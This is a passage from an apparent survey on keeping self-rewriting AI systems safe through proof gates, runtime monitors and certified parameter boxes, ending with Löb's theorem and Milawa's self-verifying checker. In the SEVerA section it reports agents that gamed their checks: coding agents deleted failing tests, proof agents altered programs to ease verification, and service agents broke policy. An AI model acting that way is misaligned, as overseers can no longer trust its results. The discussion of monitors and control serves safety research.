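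The monitor also blocks some safe behaviours because it is conservative. With 20 units of charge, the robot that has to allow for thick carpet turns back at distance 6. On a bare floor it could deliver a parcel 8 steps away and return with 4 units left, but the monitor would block that trip however the planner was rewritten. Safe behaviours are also blocked when the fallback is weaker than the planner. A skilled planner might handle a state safely, but the state still counts as unrecoverable if the fallback could not.

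The machine often cannot remove the monitor to save time. Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone has proved that it obeys the constraint, but there is no such proof for the planner with the unproved conjecture, and a million steps without a refusal don't prove it. Hamlen and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, showing that if an algorithm could always tell whether the rewritten program was equivalent to the original, it could also decide whether the original was safe.

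The machine can still remove individual checks it can prove unnecessary. Schneider describes prototypes that insert the monitor's checks into a program and then simplify each one according to the surrounding code. The robot's steps towards the charger always preserve *b* ≥ *x*, so those steps need no check.

A rewrite might also give the gate a new axiom, such as that a step never costs more than 1 unit. If the axiom follows from the existing ones, it may shorten proofs but won't let the gate prove anything new. If it doesn't follow, the gate has no proof that the planners it would accept with the new axiom are safe. The proposer can still use the assumption when deciding what to suggest, because its beliefs don't affect what the gate accepts.

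More searching cannot make up for a missing axiom. Lu demonstrates a similar limit in the program-repair experiment, which uses a tree of seven AND, OR and XOR operators with eight inputs. Changing only the four lowest operators gives 81 different functions, while changing all seven gives 2,187. One function outside the 81 returns true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true.

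To see why, suppose the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, so the required output is true. Half of the tree then receives only false inputs, and it returns false because AND, OR and XOR all return false when both their inputs are false. The top operator is a fixed AND, so the program returns false whatever the lower operators are. This function becomes reachable only when rewrites are allowed to change the top operator.

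### Can anyone certify a general system?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim against proving safety. The preprint defines a general system as one that can run any program and modify itself without restriction, and argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. It then represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns each program into its next version, and proves that no algorithm can always decide whether safety will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. If this were true in general, a guarantee covering all later rewrites would be impossible.

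Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given requirement. An earlier version, de Melo's *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), argues that designers can still construct an endless list of provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. It recommends designs that guarantee alignment from the start and always halt.

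Gumbau Mezquita replies that halting does not remove the problem. Although an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system by going through every case (which may take far too long), no algorithm can certify safety across all the finite systems a self-modifying machine might become.

This reply still concerns a verifier that has to handle every system, whereas a safety-proof gate can reject the systems it cannot prove safe. The theorem about self-modification also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It therefore does not apply to a machine with a sound gate, true axioms and a safe initial program, because that machine changes its program only when it has a proof that the next one is safe. The delivery robot is a counterexample to the broader conclusion, because it can keep adopting planners with new behaviour forever while the monitor keeps every one of them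 safe.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as general. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that monitors and programs with attached proofs can contain a system, but thinks each one sacrifices unrestricted self-modification, fast checking or exact guarantees. When a constraint meets the four conditions, the monitor removes no safe behaviour and only adds delay. Nobody has an exact check for a constraint such as "never give harmful advice", so enforcing it does require one of those sacrifices.

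Gumbau Mezquita is right about auditing systems that other people have built, since no method can certify every safe one. Auditing is easier when the builder also supplies a proof. Hamlen and colleagues observe that some constraints are undecidable for code alone but decidable for code paired with a proof, because the checker only has to verify the proof.

### Six sample rewrites

The verdicts below assume that the axioms describe the robot, its battery and the corridor, but not the robot's customers unless stated otherwise. In the last column, the new code runs inside a monitor that enforces *b* ≥ *x*.

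| Rewrite | Utility-proof gate | Safety-proof gate, no monitor | Safety-proof gate, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subroutine that gives the same results twice as fast | Accepts, if it can prove that the saved time is worth the cost of installation | Accepts | Accepts |
| A planner that groups parcels and delivers 5 a day instead of 4 | Refuses, because it has no axiom about demand | Accepts | Accepts |
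| A planner that makes separate trips and delivers 3 a day | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| A planner that delivers 5 a day but strands the robot one day in a thousand | Accepts, with suitable axioms about demand and the cost of being stranded | Refuses | Accepts, and the monitor prevents the stranding |
| A planner that is safe only if an unproved conjecture is true | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
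| A new axiom for the gate, which does not follow from the old ones | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, because the monitor checks actions and not axioms |

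## How much capability have built systems kept under proved constraints?

In theory, a monitor with an exact check and a reliable fallback removes no safe behaviour. Real systems have approximate checks, weak fallbacks and limited time, so only experiments can show how much capability they keep. The systems closest to the proposal are a framework in which a language model writes and revises programs, and two methods that limit how far training can change a neural network. None is a full self-rewriting machine, because none changes how it finds improvements.

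### A contract for every model call

An agent here is a program that calls language models and other tools to carry out a task. If a language model writes such agents and the designer selects them by test scores alone, some will score well by cheating. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from earlier work. Agents meant to add proof hints to a program changed the program itself to make it easier to verify. Coding agents deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bugs. Customer-service agents broke company policy in 68% to 76% of conversations.

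SEVerA therefore keeps performance and safety apart. A reward measures performance on training examples, and the system raises it as far as it can. The safety constraint is a *contract*, which consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output. The agent *f* must satisfy it for every possible input, including inputs that never appeared in training:

$$\forall x:\; \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x))$$

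For the agent that adds proof hints, Φ requires the input to be a readable program, and Ψ requires the output to be the same program with only hints added.

SEVerA works in four stages:

1. **Ideation.** A language model acts as the proposer. It designs components for the task, each of which wraps a call to a generative model in a contract of its own.
2. **Search.** The proposer writes a program that combines these components. It uses a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
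3. **Verification.** The verifier tries to prove that the program terminates and satisfies the overall contract. If it fails, the proposer sees which part of the program caused the failure and tries again.
4. **Learning.** Training adjusts the parameters of the models inside the program, to raise the reward and to make their outputs satisfy their contracts more often.

The system adds each verified program to a pool, shows the proposer where the best one performed badly, and repeats. To pass verification, a program must be proved safe, and the system chooses among the programs that pass by reward alone.

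Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will write, so the program calls one only through a *rejection sampler* with a verified fallback. Each component prompts the model for an output and checks it against the component's contract. If the output fails, the component adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again. In the experiments it tries up to five times, then uses the fallback, an ordinary program that Dafny has already proved to satisfy the contract.

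The proof-hint agent's fallback returns the original program unchanged. This usually doesn't help the user, but it satisfies the contract because the output doesn't differ from the original.

The contracts contain no "for all" or "there exists", so ordinary code can check any particular output exactly. This restricts what a contract can require. For example, code can easily compare two texts to check that the output differs from the input only in its hints, but it can't easily check that the output will never mislead any reader.

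### Why later training needs no new proof

Every output of a component either passed the check, and so satisfies the contract, or came from the fallback, which Dafny has proved to satisfy the contract. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The proof of the whole program uses only the components' contracts, so it also holds for all parameter values.

SEVerA combines a Simplex-style check with a gate. New program code needs a new proof, but new parameters don't, because the checks still apply at run time.

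Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for a formula to fit noisy data generated from √(1.23*x*). The contract contains two facts the user already knows about the formula. It is at least *x*^0.8 for *x* between 0 and 1, and at least √*x* for *x* above 1.

The proposer first suggests *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*, where small neural networks output *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this program because both outputs could be 0, which would make the result too low.

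The second suggestion is

$$f(x) = a\,x^d, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \qquad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8$$

Raising the exponent lowers the value when *x* is between 0 and 1 and increases it when *x* is above 1, so *x*ᵈ is at least *x*^0.8 in the first case and at least *x*^0.5, or √*x*, in the second. Multiplying by *a*, which is at least 1, cannot lower either value. Every permitted choice of *a* and *d* therefore satisfies the contract, and training can search among them for the best one. If a network outputs a value outside its range, the fallback moves it to the nearest end of the range. Training found *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

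The guarantee depends on axioms that users supply about the tools a program may call, and SEVerA does not verify these axioms. In the customer-service tasks, for example, one axiom is that handing a customer over to a human never breaks the policy. SEVerA also assumes that the translator from Dafny into Python, in which the agents run, is correct. The contracts do not limit how many model calls an agent makes or how much it spends.

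Banerjee and colleagues also prove that for any model, some verified program scores at least as well as the model alone, provided that the reward always ranks a permitted output above a forbidden one and a fallback exists. The program returns the model's output if it is permitted and otherwise returns the fallback's, which the reward ranks higher.

The theorem depends mainly on its condition on the reward. If the reward counts satisfied customers, an agent that grants a forbidden refund may score higher than one that refuses it, in which case the constraint lowers the score an agent can reach. The theorem also shows only that a good program exists, not that the proposer will find it.

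### Results on four kinds of task

Two of the test sets, HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, consist of programs that need proof hints. The agents for these call Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters the researchers could not train. In τ²-bench, an agent must resolve requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline without breaking company policy. In GSM-Symbolic, an agent must turn school mathematics questions into algebraic expressions. The agents for τ²-bench and GSM-Symbolic call Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained only for GSM-Symbolic.

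| Test set | Best earlier system | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | – | 66.0% |

A Dafny task counts as solved only if the program verifies and the agent has changed nothing but the hints. The earlier system on τ²-bench is Agent-C, a hand-built agent that checks each action against the same policies. The earlier system on GSM-Symbolic is CRANE, which forces a model to follow a grammar while it writes.

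SEVerA violated no constraint on any test set. The version without constraints violated them in 5.1% of cases on HumanEvalDafny, 7.9% on DafnyBench, 10.3% on the shop tasks and 25.5% on the airline tasks. The constraints added a moderate amount of running time. SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program on HumanEvalDafny, compared with 15.7 without constraints and 9.8 for a plain call to the model.

The fourth task was to find a formula for each of 35 datasets. SEVerA found a verified formula for 33 of them and returned nothing for the other two. PySR, an established program, returned a formula for all 35, but 22 of those formulas broke the constraints on the test data.

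Several of these test sets are very small. The airline set has 50 tasks, but only 38 remain after removing 10 for training and 2 that the proposer saw as examples, so its percentages in the table correspond to 15, 17 and 20 successes. Banerjee and colleagues point out that SEVerA with the small Qwen model beat Agent-C with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 47.3%, but the difference is two tasks.

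### Did the constraints make the agents better?

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the constraints improved performance, because ruling out shortcuts steered the search towards better programs. If this held generally, a gate that requires proofs of safety would both recover capability and add to it.

The Dafny results are the best evidence that a system can keep its capability under proved constraints. SEVerA solved more tasks than the unconstrained version even when cheating counted as success: 97.0% against 88.9% on HumanEvalDafny, and 89.1% against 84.8% on DafnyBench. The DafnyBench difference is unlikely to be due to luck because the benchmark has about 700 test programs.

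But the version with constraints has feedback as well as a proof, since each component reports to the model which conditions its last attempt failed. To measure the effect of this feedback, Banerjee and colleagues removed the error messages on HumanEvalDafny but kept the contracts and the fallback. The success rate fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, and use of the fallback rose from 5.1% to 9.1%.

So about 8 of the 12 percentage points separating SEVerA from its unconstrained version depend on the error messages. An engineer could send such messages without proving anything, though a constraint precise enough to prove supplies them automatically. This benefit is separate from pruning bad programs out of the search.

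On the shop tasks, SEVerA was already 7 points ahead of Agent-C without constraints, so more than half of its lead comes from the search for better programs. The constraints account for another 4 requests out of 97 on the shop tasks and 3 out of 38 on the airline tasks, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

The headline result on GSM-Symbolic compares a trained model with an untrained one. Only 47 questions were left for testing. CRANE answered 21 correctly, while SEVerA answered 25 before training and 31 after. Training only to satisfy the contracts added 1 correct answer, and training only for correct answers added 4. Combining the two added 6, just two more than training for correct answers alone. The more important result is that training changed the model substantially without causing any violations, as expected from the proof.

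The fallback rate also indicates how much capability the constraints take away. The fallback produced the final output in 2.1% of cases on GSM-Symbolic, 5.1% on HumanEvalDafny, 7.9% on DafnyBench, 15.6% on the shop tasks and 21.6% on the airline tasks. By itself it solved at most 5.4% of tasks, except on DafnyBench, where it solved 29.3% because some programs need no hints. Airline customers therefore often received a response that was permitted but probably useless.

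SEVerA still leads the best earlier systems by between 5.9 and 21.3 points when the cases in which its fallback acted are excluded, so the fallback did not produce the lead. The constraints may not have produced it either, because the earlier systems also differ from SEVerA in other ways.

The weaker claim is well supported. On all four test sets that had an unconstrained version for comparison, the constraints removed every violation without lowering the success rate. But the constraints were easy to satisfy. On GSM-Symbolic, for example, an agent that answered "0" to every question would never violate the contract.

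### A box around the present parameters

SEVerA's proof doesn't cover the models themselves, so it holds however bad they become, as long as the checks and fallbacks remain. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a property of the network itself, so the network needs no check at run time.

They start from a common problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one. Their constraint is that the error on the old task must stay below some limit *δ*. Let *θ* be the network's present parameters, and let *φ* measure the error on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. They look for a connected region *T* that contains *θ* and satisfies

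$$\forall \theta' \in T:\; E[\varphi(\theta', x, y)] \le \delta$$

Any training method is then safe if the system moves the result back into *T* whenever it falls outside. The proof is completed before the update and holds for any data or algorithm the update uses.

A region that contains only *θ* satisfies the definition but permits no learning, so the method searches for a large region. It uses a box, which gives each parameter its own interval and can therefore be wide for parameters that hardly matter and narrow for important ones. The Lipschitz-ball verifier, by contrast, allows the same distance in every direction.

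The method shows that a box is safe using *interval bound propagation*. If a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, its output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the calculation continues until it gives limits on the network's final scores. If the lower limit for the correct answer is higher than the upper limit for any other, every network in the box answers correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network once.

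An optimisation program then enlarges the box. It works with the quantity

$$|T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_{\mathrm{IBP}}(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i)\right)$$

Here *α* lists the ends of all the intervals, |*T*(*α*)| measures the size of the box, and *φ* with the subscript IBP is the highest error that interval bound propagation allows for one of *n* examples. The program adjusts *α* to increase the expression and raises the weight *λ* while the error limit is broken, which pushes the box back towards safety. Because this search can overshoot, a separate calculation certifies the box it returns.

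Training on the new task can then proceed as usual. After an update, the system moves any parameter that has left its interval to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.2 to 0.5 and training produces 0.7, the parameter becomes 0.5.

The certificate is partly statistical, because the old task is known only through examples. If the error lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, requires a safety margin of

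$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where *N* is the number of examples and *β* is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 examples and *β* = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy on the old task, the calculation must therefore show at least 94.8% on the examples. These must be fresh examples that played no part in choosing the box.

The 1% risk applies to the whole box, no matter how many updates stay inside it, but each new box has its own risk.

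### What the box leaves free to change

Interval bound propagation often overestimates how much a network's outputs can vary, because it ignores dependencies between quantities. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the network subtracts that output from itself. The true result is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4.

Such errors build up as a network gets deeper and wider. Changes in the early layers pass through more of the later calculations, so the method has to restrict those layers to very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to be effectively frozen, with most of the freedom to change in the last layers. The method would then rule out reorganising the early layers, even when doing so was safe, because it could not prove the change safe.

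A box's size also predicted its usefulness poorly. The optimisation kept finding larger boxes by widening the intervals of parameters that had little effect on the output. The boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early in the search, so the method saves boxes along the way and uses the one that works best on the new data. If a small sample of a future task is available, the method can also use it to decide which parameters should have wider intervals.

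One set of experiments splits MNIST's ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network has two small convolutional layers and one further layer. When the network received a label identifying each image's task, all the continual-learning methods preserved performance on old tasks well. Without that label, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their method was competitive with standard methods, which have no guarantees.

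In the hardest version, the network must recognise every digit it has seen so far. The method beat A-GEM, an established technique that also stores old examples, on this version, but it needed 15,000 stored examples, a quarter of MNIST's training images.

The experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million parameters. Training on the first task could change the whole network, but later tasks could change only the final layer, which has about 5,000 parameters if it distinguishes ten classes. Because the earlier layers were then fixed, the intervals could grow only in that final layer. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the method would work if the whole network could change.

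They also adapted text classifiers that use representations from language models. One experiment was on hate speech, and another extended a classifier of English reviews to other languages. In the review experiment, the certificates remained informative for every model they tried, accuracy on English held up, and the adapted classifiers beat the baseline on the new languages.

All these guarantees are about average accuracy. A network that is right 95% of the time meets a 90% accuracy requirement, even if one of its mistakes is disastrous.

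### Safe actions in every listed state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box but requires a safe action in every dangerous state. Its agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and receiving rewards. In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and some squares are holes in the ice. The agent learns one lake and then has to learn a second with holes in different places.

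An engineer first supplies a rule that identifies every move that could lead straight into a hole. Writing this rule requires much less knowledge than building a full model of the lake. The network gives each move a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. In every square with a dangerous move, the most probable move must be safe.

This requirement is awkward for an optimisation program, because the most probable move can change abruptly. SafeAdapt replaces it with a condition on the total probability of the safe moves. If a square has *M* safe moves, the condition is

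$$\sum_{a\ \mathrm{safe}} \pi(a \mid s) > \frac{M}{M+1}$$

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to move *a* in square *s*. At least one safe move must then have a probability above 1/(*M* + 1), while all the dangerous moves together have less than that. With three safe moves, for example, their total must exceed 0.75.

The condition rejects some safe networks. If one safe move has probability 0.25 and four dangerous ones have 0.1875 each, the agent will choose the safe move. But the condition requires a probability above 0.5, so the method cannot certify this network.

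SafeAdapt then looks for a large box of weights around those of the trained network in which interval bound propagation proves the condition for every listed square. While the agent learns the second lake, SafeAdapt moves any update that leaves the box back inside. A monitor could also keep the agent out of the holes, but it might hide that the network itself no longer avoids them.

The rule checks only one move ahead, so SafeAdapt assumes that every dangerous state offers at least one safe move. The delivery robot has no safe move once it lacks the charge to get home, so the engineer would have to label any earlier move that breaks the invariant *b* ≥ *x* as dangerous. Choosing these labels is therefore the hard part of the safety proof, and the method assumes they are already supplied.

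After learning a second 4×4 lake, the agents behaved as follows. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Dangerous squares with a safe choice, first lake | Runs with a safe path, first lake | Runs that reached the goal, first lake | Runs that reached the goal, second lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

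Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to parameters that were important for the old task, but doesn't forbid them. Agents trained with it still chose a safe action in 94% of the dangerous squares, but four runs in ten ended in a hole, because one unsafe choice on the usual route is enough to cause a fall. SafeAdapt prevented these falls without reducing performance on the second lake.

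In the second test, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again matched unrestricted training on the new task, with an average reward of 0.96. But on the old task, its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with unrestricted training. Each good apple is worth 1, so the agent still avoided the poison but collected roughly one apple fewer. The proof preserved only the stated constraint, so the agent could still lose other things it had learned.

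SafeAdapt reached the new goal in every run on 4×4 and 6×6 lakes, but its success rate on 8×8 lakes was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for unrestricted training. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so 0.88 is closer to seven successes in eight runs than to any result possible with the ten runs that Anisimov and colleagues describe. All of SafeAdapt's networks still chose safely in every dangerous square of the first lake, whereas networks trained without restrictions on 8×8 lakes did so in only about half of those squares.

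The guarantee covers only the old lake, so the agent may fall through the ice any number of times while it learns the new one. Extending the guarantee to the new lake would require labels for its dangerous moves and a network that already avoided them, because the method can only preserve existing safety.

### What stays fixed in each system

| | Banerjee and colleagues | Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Anisimov and colleagues |
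|---|---|---|---|
| System | SEVerA | Certified boxes for model updates | SafeAdapt |
| What may change | The agent's program, its prompts and the parameters of the models it calls | A network's parameters, inside a box | The parameters of the network that chooses actions, inside a box |
| What the proof covers | Every output of the agent | Average performance on earlier tasks, with high probability | The chosen action in every listed state of the old task |
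| Main cost | 1.1 to 2.5 times the running time of the model alone, and a fallback in 2% to 22% of cases | Little freedom in the early layers of deep networks | A list of every dangerous state, and some failures on the largest grid |
| Size of the models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without training, and Qwen3-8B with training | Small image networks, the final layer of ResNet18, and text classifiers | About 5,600 and 73,000 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes |
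| Does it alter its own improvement procedure? | No | No | No |

SEVerA comes closest to a self-rewriting machine, because its proposer can write entirely new programs. But these programs annotate code or serve customers, and none of them replaces the proposer. The search loop and the verifier also stay the same.

The safety proof does not depend on the proposer, so a better proposer could replace the current one without a new proof, provided it could not alter the verifier, the axioms or the checks. This is an inference from the design, and the experiments give no evidence on whether improvements would then build on one another.

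The certified boxes also work with any training method, so a system could change its learning algorithm any number of times. But the network's parameters must stay inside the box for every task it has learned, and the region the boxes share can only shrink as tasks are added, which limits the room for further learning. With stored examples of the old tasks, the method can instead compute one new box for all of them, but that requires another certificate.

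All three systems also leave the rules for accepting a change as their designers wrote them, unlike Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker.

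## Can the machine also rewrite the gate that checks its rewrites?

A machine can safely replace the proof checker in its gate if it proves that the new checker accepts only statements that could already be proved under the old one. No consistent machine can prove the stronger claim that everything the new checker accepts is true if that checker uses the machine's own logic. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis completed in 2009, replaced its proof checker ten times by proving the weaker claim.

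Planners are easier to replace than gates. The safety proof for a new planner doesn't have to show that the next planner will be safe, because the gate will require a separate proof of that. The guarantee about all later versions depends on the designers' confidence in the gate's logic, and the machine never has to prove that this logic is reliable.

To approve a new gate as safe, the old gate needs a proof that the new one will only ever accept safe rewrites. It can't get this proof by examining the rewrites, because they haven't been written yet. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the paper, explains that an agent able to predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. The proof therefore has to be about the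 new gate's rule for accepting rewrites, not its individual decisions.

MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but argues that proofs are the best available model of abstract reasoning. A safety-proof gate does rely on formal proofs, so the results apply to it directly.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the new gate uses the same logic as the old one. Call this logic *T*, and write □*φ* for the statement that *T* proves *φ*. To rely on the new gate's proofs, the machine would need to prove □*φ* → *φ*, meaning that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true. This looks harmless, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

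$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

A logic that contains a modest amount of arithmetic can prove "if *φ* is provable in this logic, then *φ* is true" only when it can already prove *φ*.

There is a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*.
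2. Add "not *φ*" to *T* as an axiom, and call the result *T\**. In *T\**, *φ* is false, so □*φ* must be false too. *T\** therefore proves that *T* does not prove *φ*.
3. Adding "not *φ*" to *T* produces a contradiction exactly when *T* proves *φ*. *T\** has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *T\** must be inconsistent.
5. "Not *φ*" therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *φ*.

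### Why a gate cannot approve its own copy

Let Safe(*r*) be the statement that rewrite *r* preserves the safety invariant. The old gate accepts *r* only when given a proof of Safe(*r*) in *T*, and the new gate applies the same rule.

1. If the new gate accepts *r*, then *T* proves Safe(*r*).
2. To show that the new gate accepts only safe rewrites, the old gate needs a proof in *T* that □Safe(*r*) → Safe(*r*) for every *r*.
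3. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves Safe(*r*) for every *r*.
4. One possible rewrite is a planner that walks the delivery robot outward until its battery is empty. *T* can easily prove that this planner is unsafe, so *T* is inconsistent.

If *T* is consistent, the machine can't prove that the new gate is safe, even if it is an exact copy of the old one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They were working on *tiling agents*, which build successors that reason as they do. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later online essay, summarises their conclusion that an agent can trust only reasoners whose logic is strictly weaker than its own. Here, trusting a reasoner means formally proving that its conclusions will be true.

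The obstacle remains even if the machine no longer has to prove that a rewrite increases utility. The derivation above does not involve utility, and Fallenstein and Soares found that the obstacle can stop an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites".

They also found that careless ways around the obstacle fail. For example, a robot might have to deliver an urgent parcel eventually, and be allowed to wait only if it can prove that it will deliver the parcel later. If it could rely on its own future proofs, it could reason that tomorrow it will either deliver the parcel or wait with a proof of later delivery. Either way the parcel arrives, so it may wait today. It can repeat this argument every day and never deliver the parcel. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

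### Keep the checker, or weaken the logic

The simplest response is to leave the checker alone, as Simplex does with its decision module. Amin describes a recent version in which language models can propose changes together with proofs, and only a small, independent checker has to be trusted. If the checker is adequate, leaving it alone gives up little, because everything else can change. But the machine must then write every future proof in the form the original checker accepts, and it can never speed up checking by changing the checker's rules.

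Another response is to give each new gate a weaker logic. Let *T₀* be an ordinary logic, and let *T₁* be *T₀* with extra axioms stating that every safety claim provable in *T₀* is true. *T₁* can prove that a gate using *T₀* accepts only safe rewrites. It can't prove this about a gate that uses *T₁*, but a logic *T₂* with similar axioms about *T₁* can.

A machine that starts with *T₁₀₀* can replace its gate 100 times, moving down one logic each time until it reaches *T₀*. Each replacement may also prevent the machine from making some rewrites, because their safety proofs used the axioms it has just given up. Designers could start with a logic numbered in the millions, but the number of replacements would still be finite, and they would have to trust more axioms at the outset.

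Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give an example of such an axiom. Working in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic, they built a principle of the form "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*". To justify it, they assumed that a *large cardinal* exists. This is an infinite number so big that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove it exists. An extension of the principle needed an infinite hierarchy of such numbers.

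*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that the loss of strength matters. A commenter on the paper objected that an agent could believe its logic is sound without building that belief into the logic, but it still couldn't trust agents that shared the belief, and so couldn't trust itself. The reply was that an agent only has to trust what another proves in their shared logic, and the other agent needs no belief about that logic's soundness.

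This reply works for a single replacement, but the obstacle returns with the second. If the second agent later has to approve a third agent's gate on the same grounds, it also needs the extra belief, and the first agent must then trust a reasoner that holds it.

### Prove that nothing new gets through

The remaining response changes what the old gate has to prove. It doesn't ask whether the new checker's conclusions are true, only whether the old checker could have reached them:

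$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{new}(x) \Rightarrow \exists p:\; \mathrm{old}(p) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{conclusion}(p) = \mathrm{conclusion}(x)$$

The formula means that whenever the new checker accepts *x* as a proof of some statement, there is a proof *p* of the same statement that the old checker would accept. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the formula is only about which proofs exist. If the new checker is an exact copy of the old one, the formula is trivial to prove, since *p* can be *x* itself.

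The designers trust the old checker because they believe its logic is sound. If the formula is true, the same belief gives them reason to trust the new checker. The machine only follows the designers' rule to install a new checker once it has proved this formula, so it doesn't have to prove that its logic is sound.

The old checker will still reject some harmless new ones. If a new checker would start accepting everything once it found a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, the old checker must reject it even if the conjecture is true, just as it had to reject the planner whose safety depended on such a conjecture.

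### Milawa's eleven levels

Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, applied this method to software that checks proofs about other programs. Such proofs are usually too long and dull for mathematicians to check by hand. Software that can handle them is so complicated that it may contain mistakes itself, which led Davis to ask "who verifies the verifier?" Using the prover to check itself would not settle the question, because a faulty prover could wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness.

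Davis began with a checker simple enough for people to inspect. This Level 1 checker goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step uses one of the most basic rules of logic. One such rule is that "*A* or *B*" follows from *B*.

Milawa's *switch* command replaces the current checker with a new one. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that Milawa carries out the command only if the current checker has already accepted a proof of the new checker's *fidelity claim*, which is the formula above with the Level 1 checker as "old". Even Level 11 must therefore be proved faithful to Level 1 directly, not just to Level 10.

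A small example shows how a new checker can be more powerful without proving anything new. Level 2 has a rule that turns "*A* or *B*" into "*B* or *A*" in one step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it can do the same in three lines:

1. *A* or *B* (given)
2. not *A*, or *A* (a basic rule)
3. *B* or *A* (from lines 1 and 2, by the cut rule)

The cut rule combines "*A* or *B*" with "not *A*, or *C*" to give "*B* or *C*". Here *C* is *A*.

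To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that produces these lines for any *A* and *B*. He then proved that its output is always a well-formed proof, has the right conclusion and passes the Level 1 checker. Nobody has to run the function, because this result shows that the long proof exists. Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind, one of which replaces eight Level 1 steps.

Later levels add larger shortcuts, such as splitting a problem into cases and rewriting expressions with theorems already proved. A single step at Level 11 can apply a sequence of proof methods. Moore points out in *Milawa* that once Level 11 is installed, the system never has to write out a detailed proof again.

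Going directly from Level 1 to Level 11 was impractical because the proof would have been too large. Davis instead used the finished Level 11 prover, before anyone had reason to trust it, to find a fidelity proof for every level. He then translated each one into a proof that the level below could check. Level 1 checked the proof for Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof for Level 3, and so on. The untrusted prover only proposed proofs, so a mistake in them could waste time but could not install a bad checker.

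A safety-proof gate could use the same method, although this is an inference from Milawa. Suppose the delivery robot's gate checks a long proof for each new planner, and these proofs all follow the same pattern. A new checker could instead use one rule that accepts any planner that tests *b* ≥ *x* + 2 immediately before each outward step, heads home if the test fails, and cannot alter the gate or the battery reading. To accept this checker, the old gate would need one proof that every such planner has a full safety proof. After that, the new checker would only need to confirm that each planner has this form.

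### Faster checking without a proof of speed

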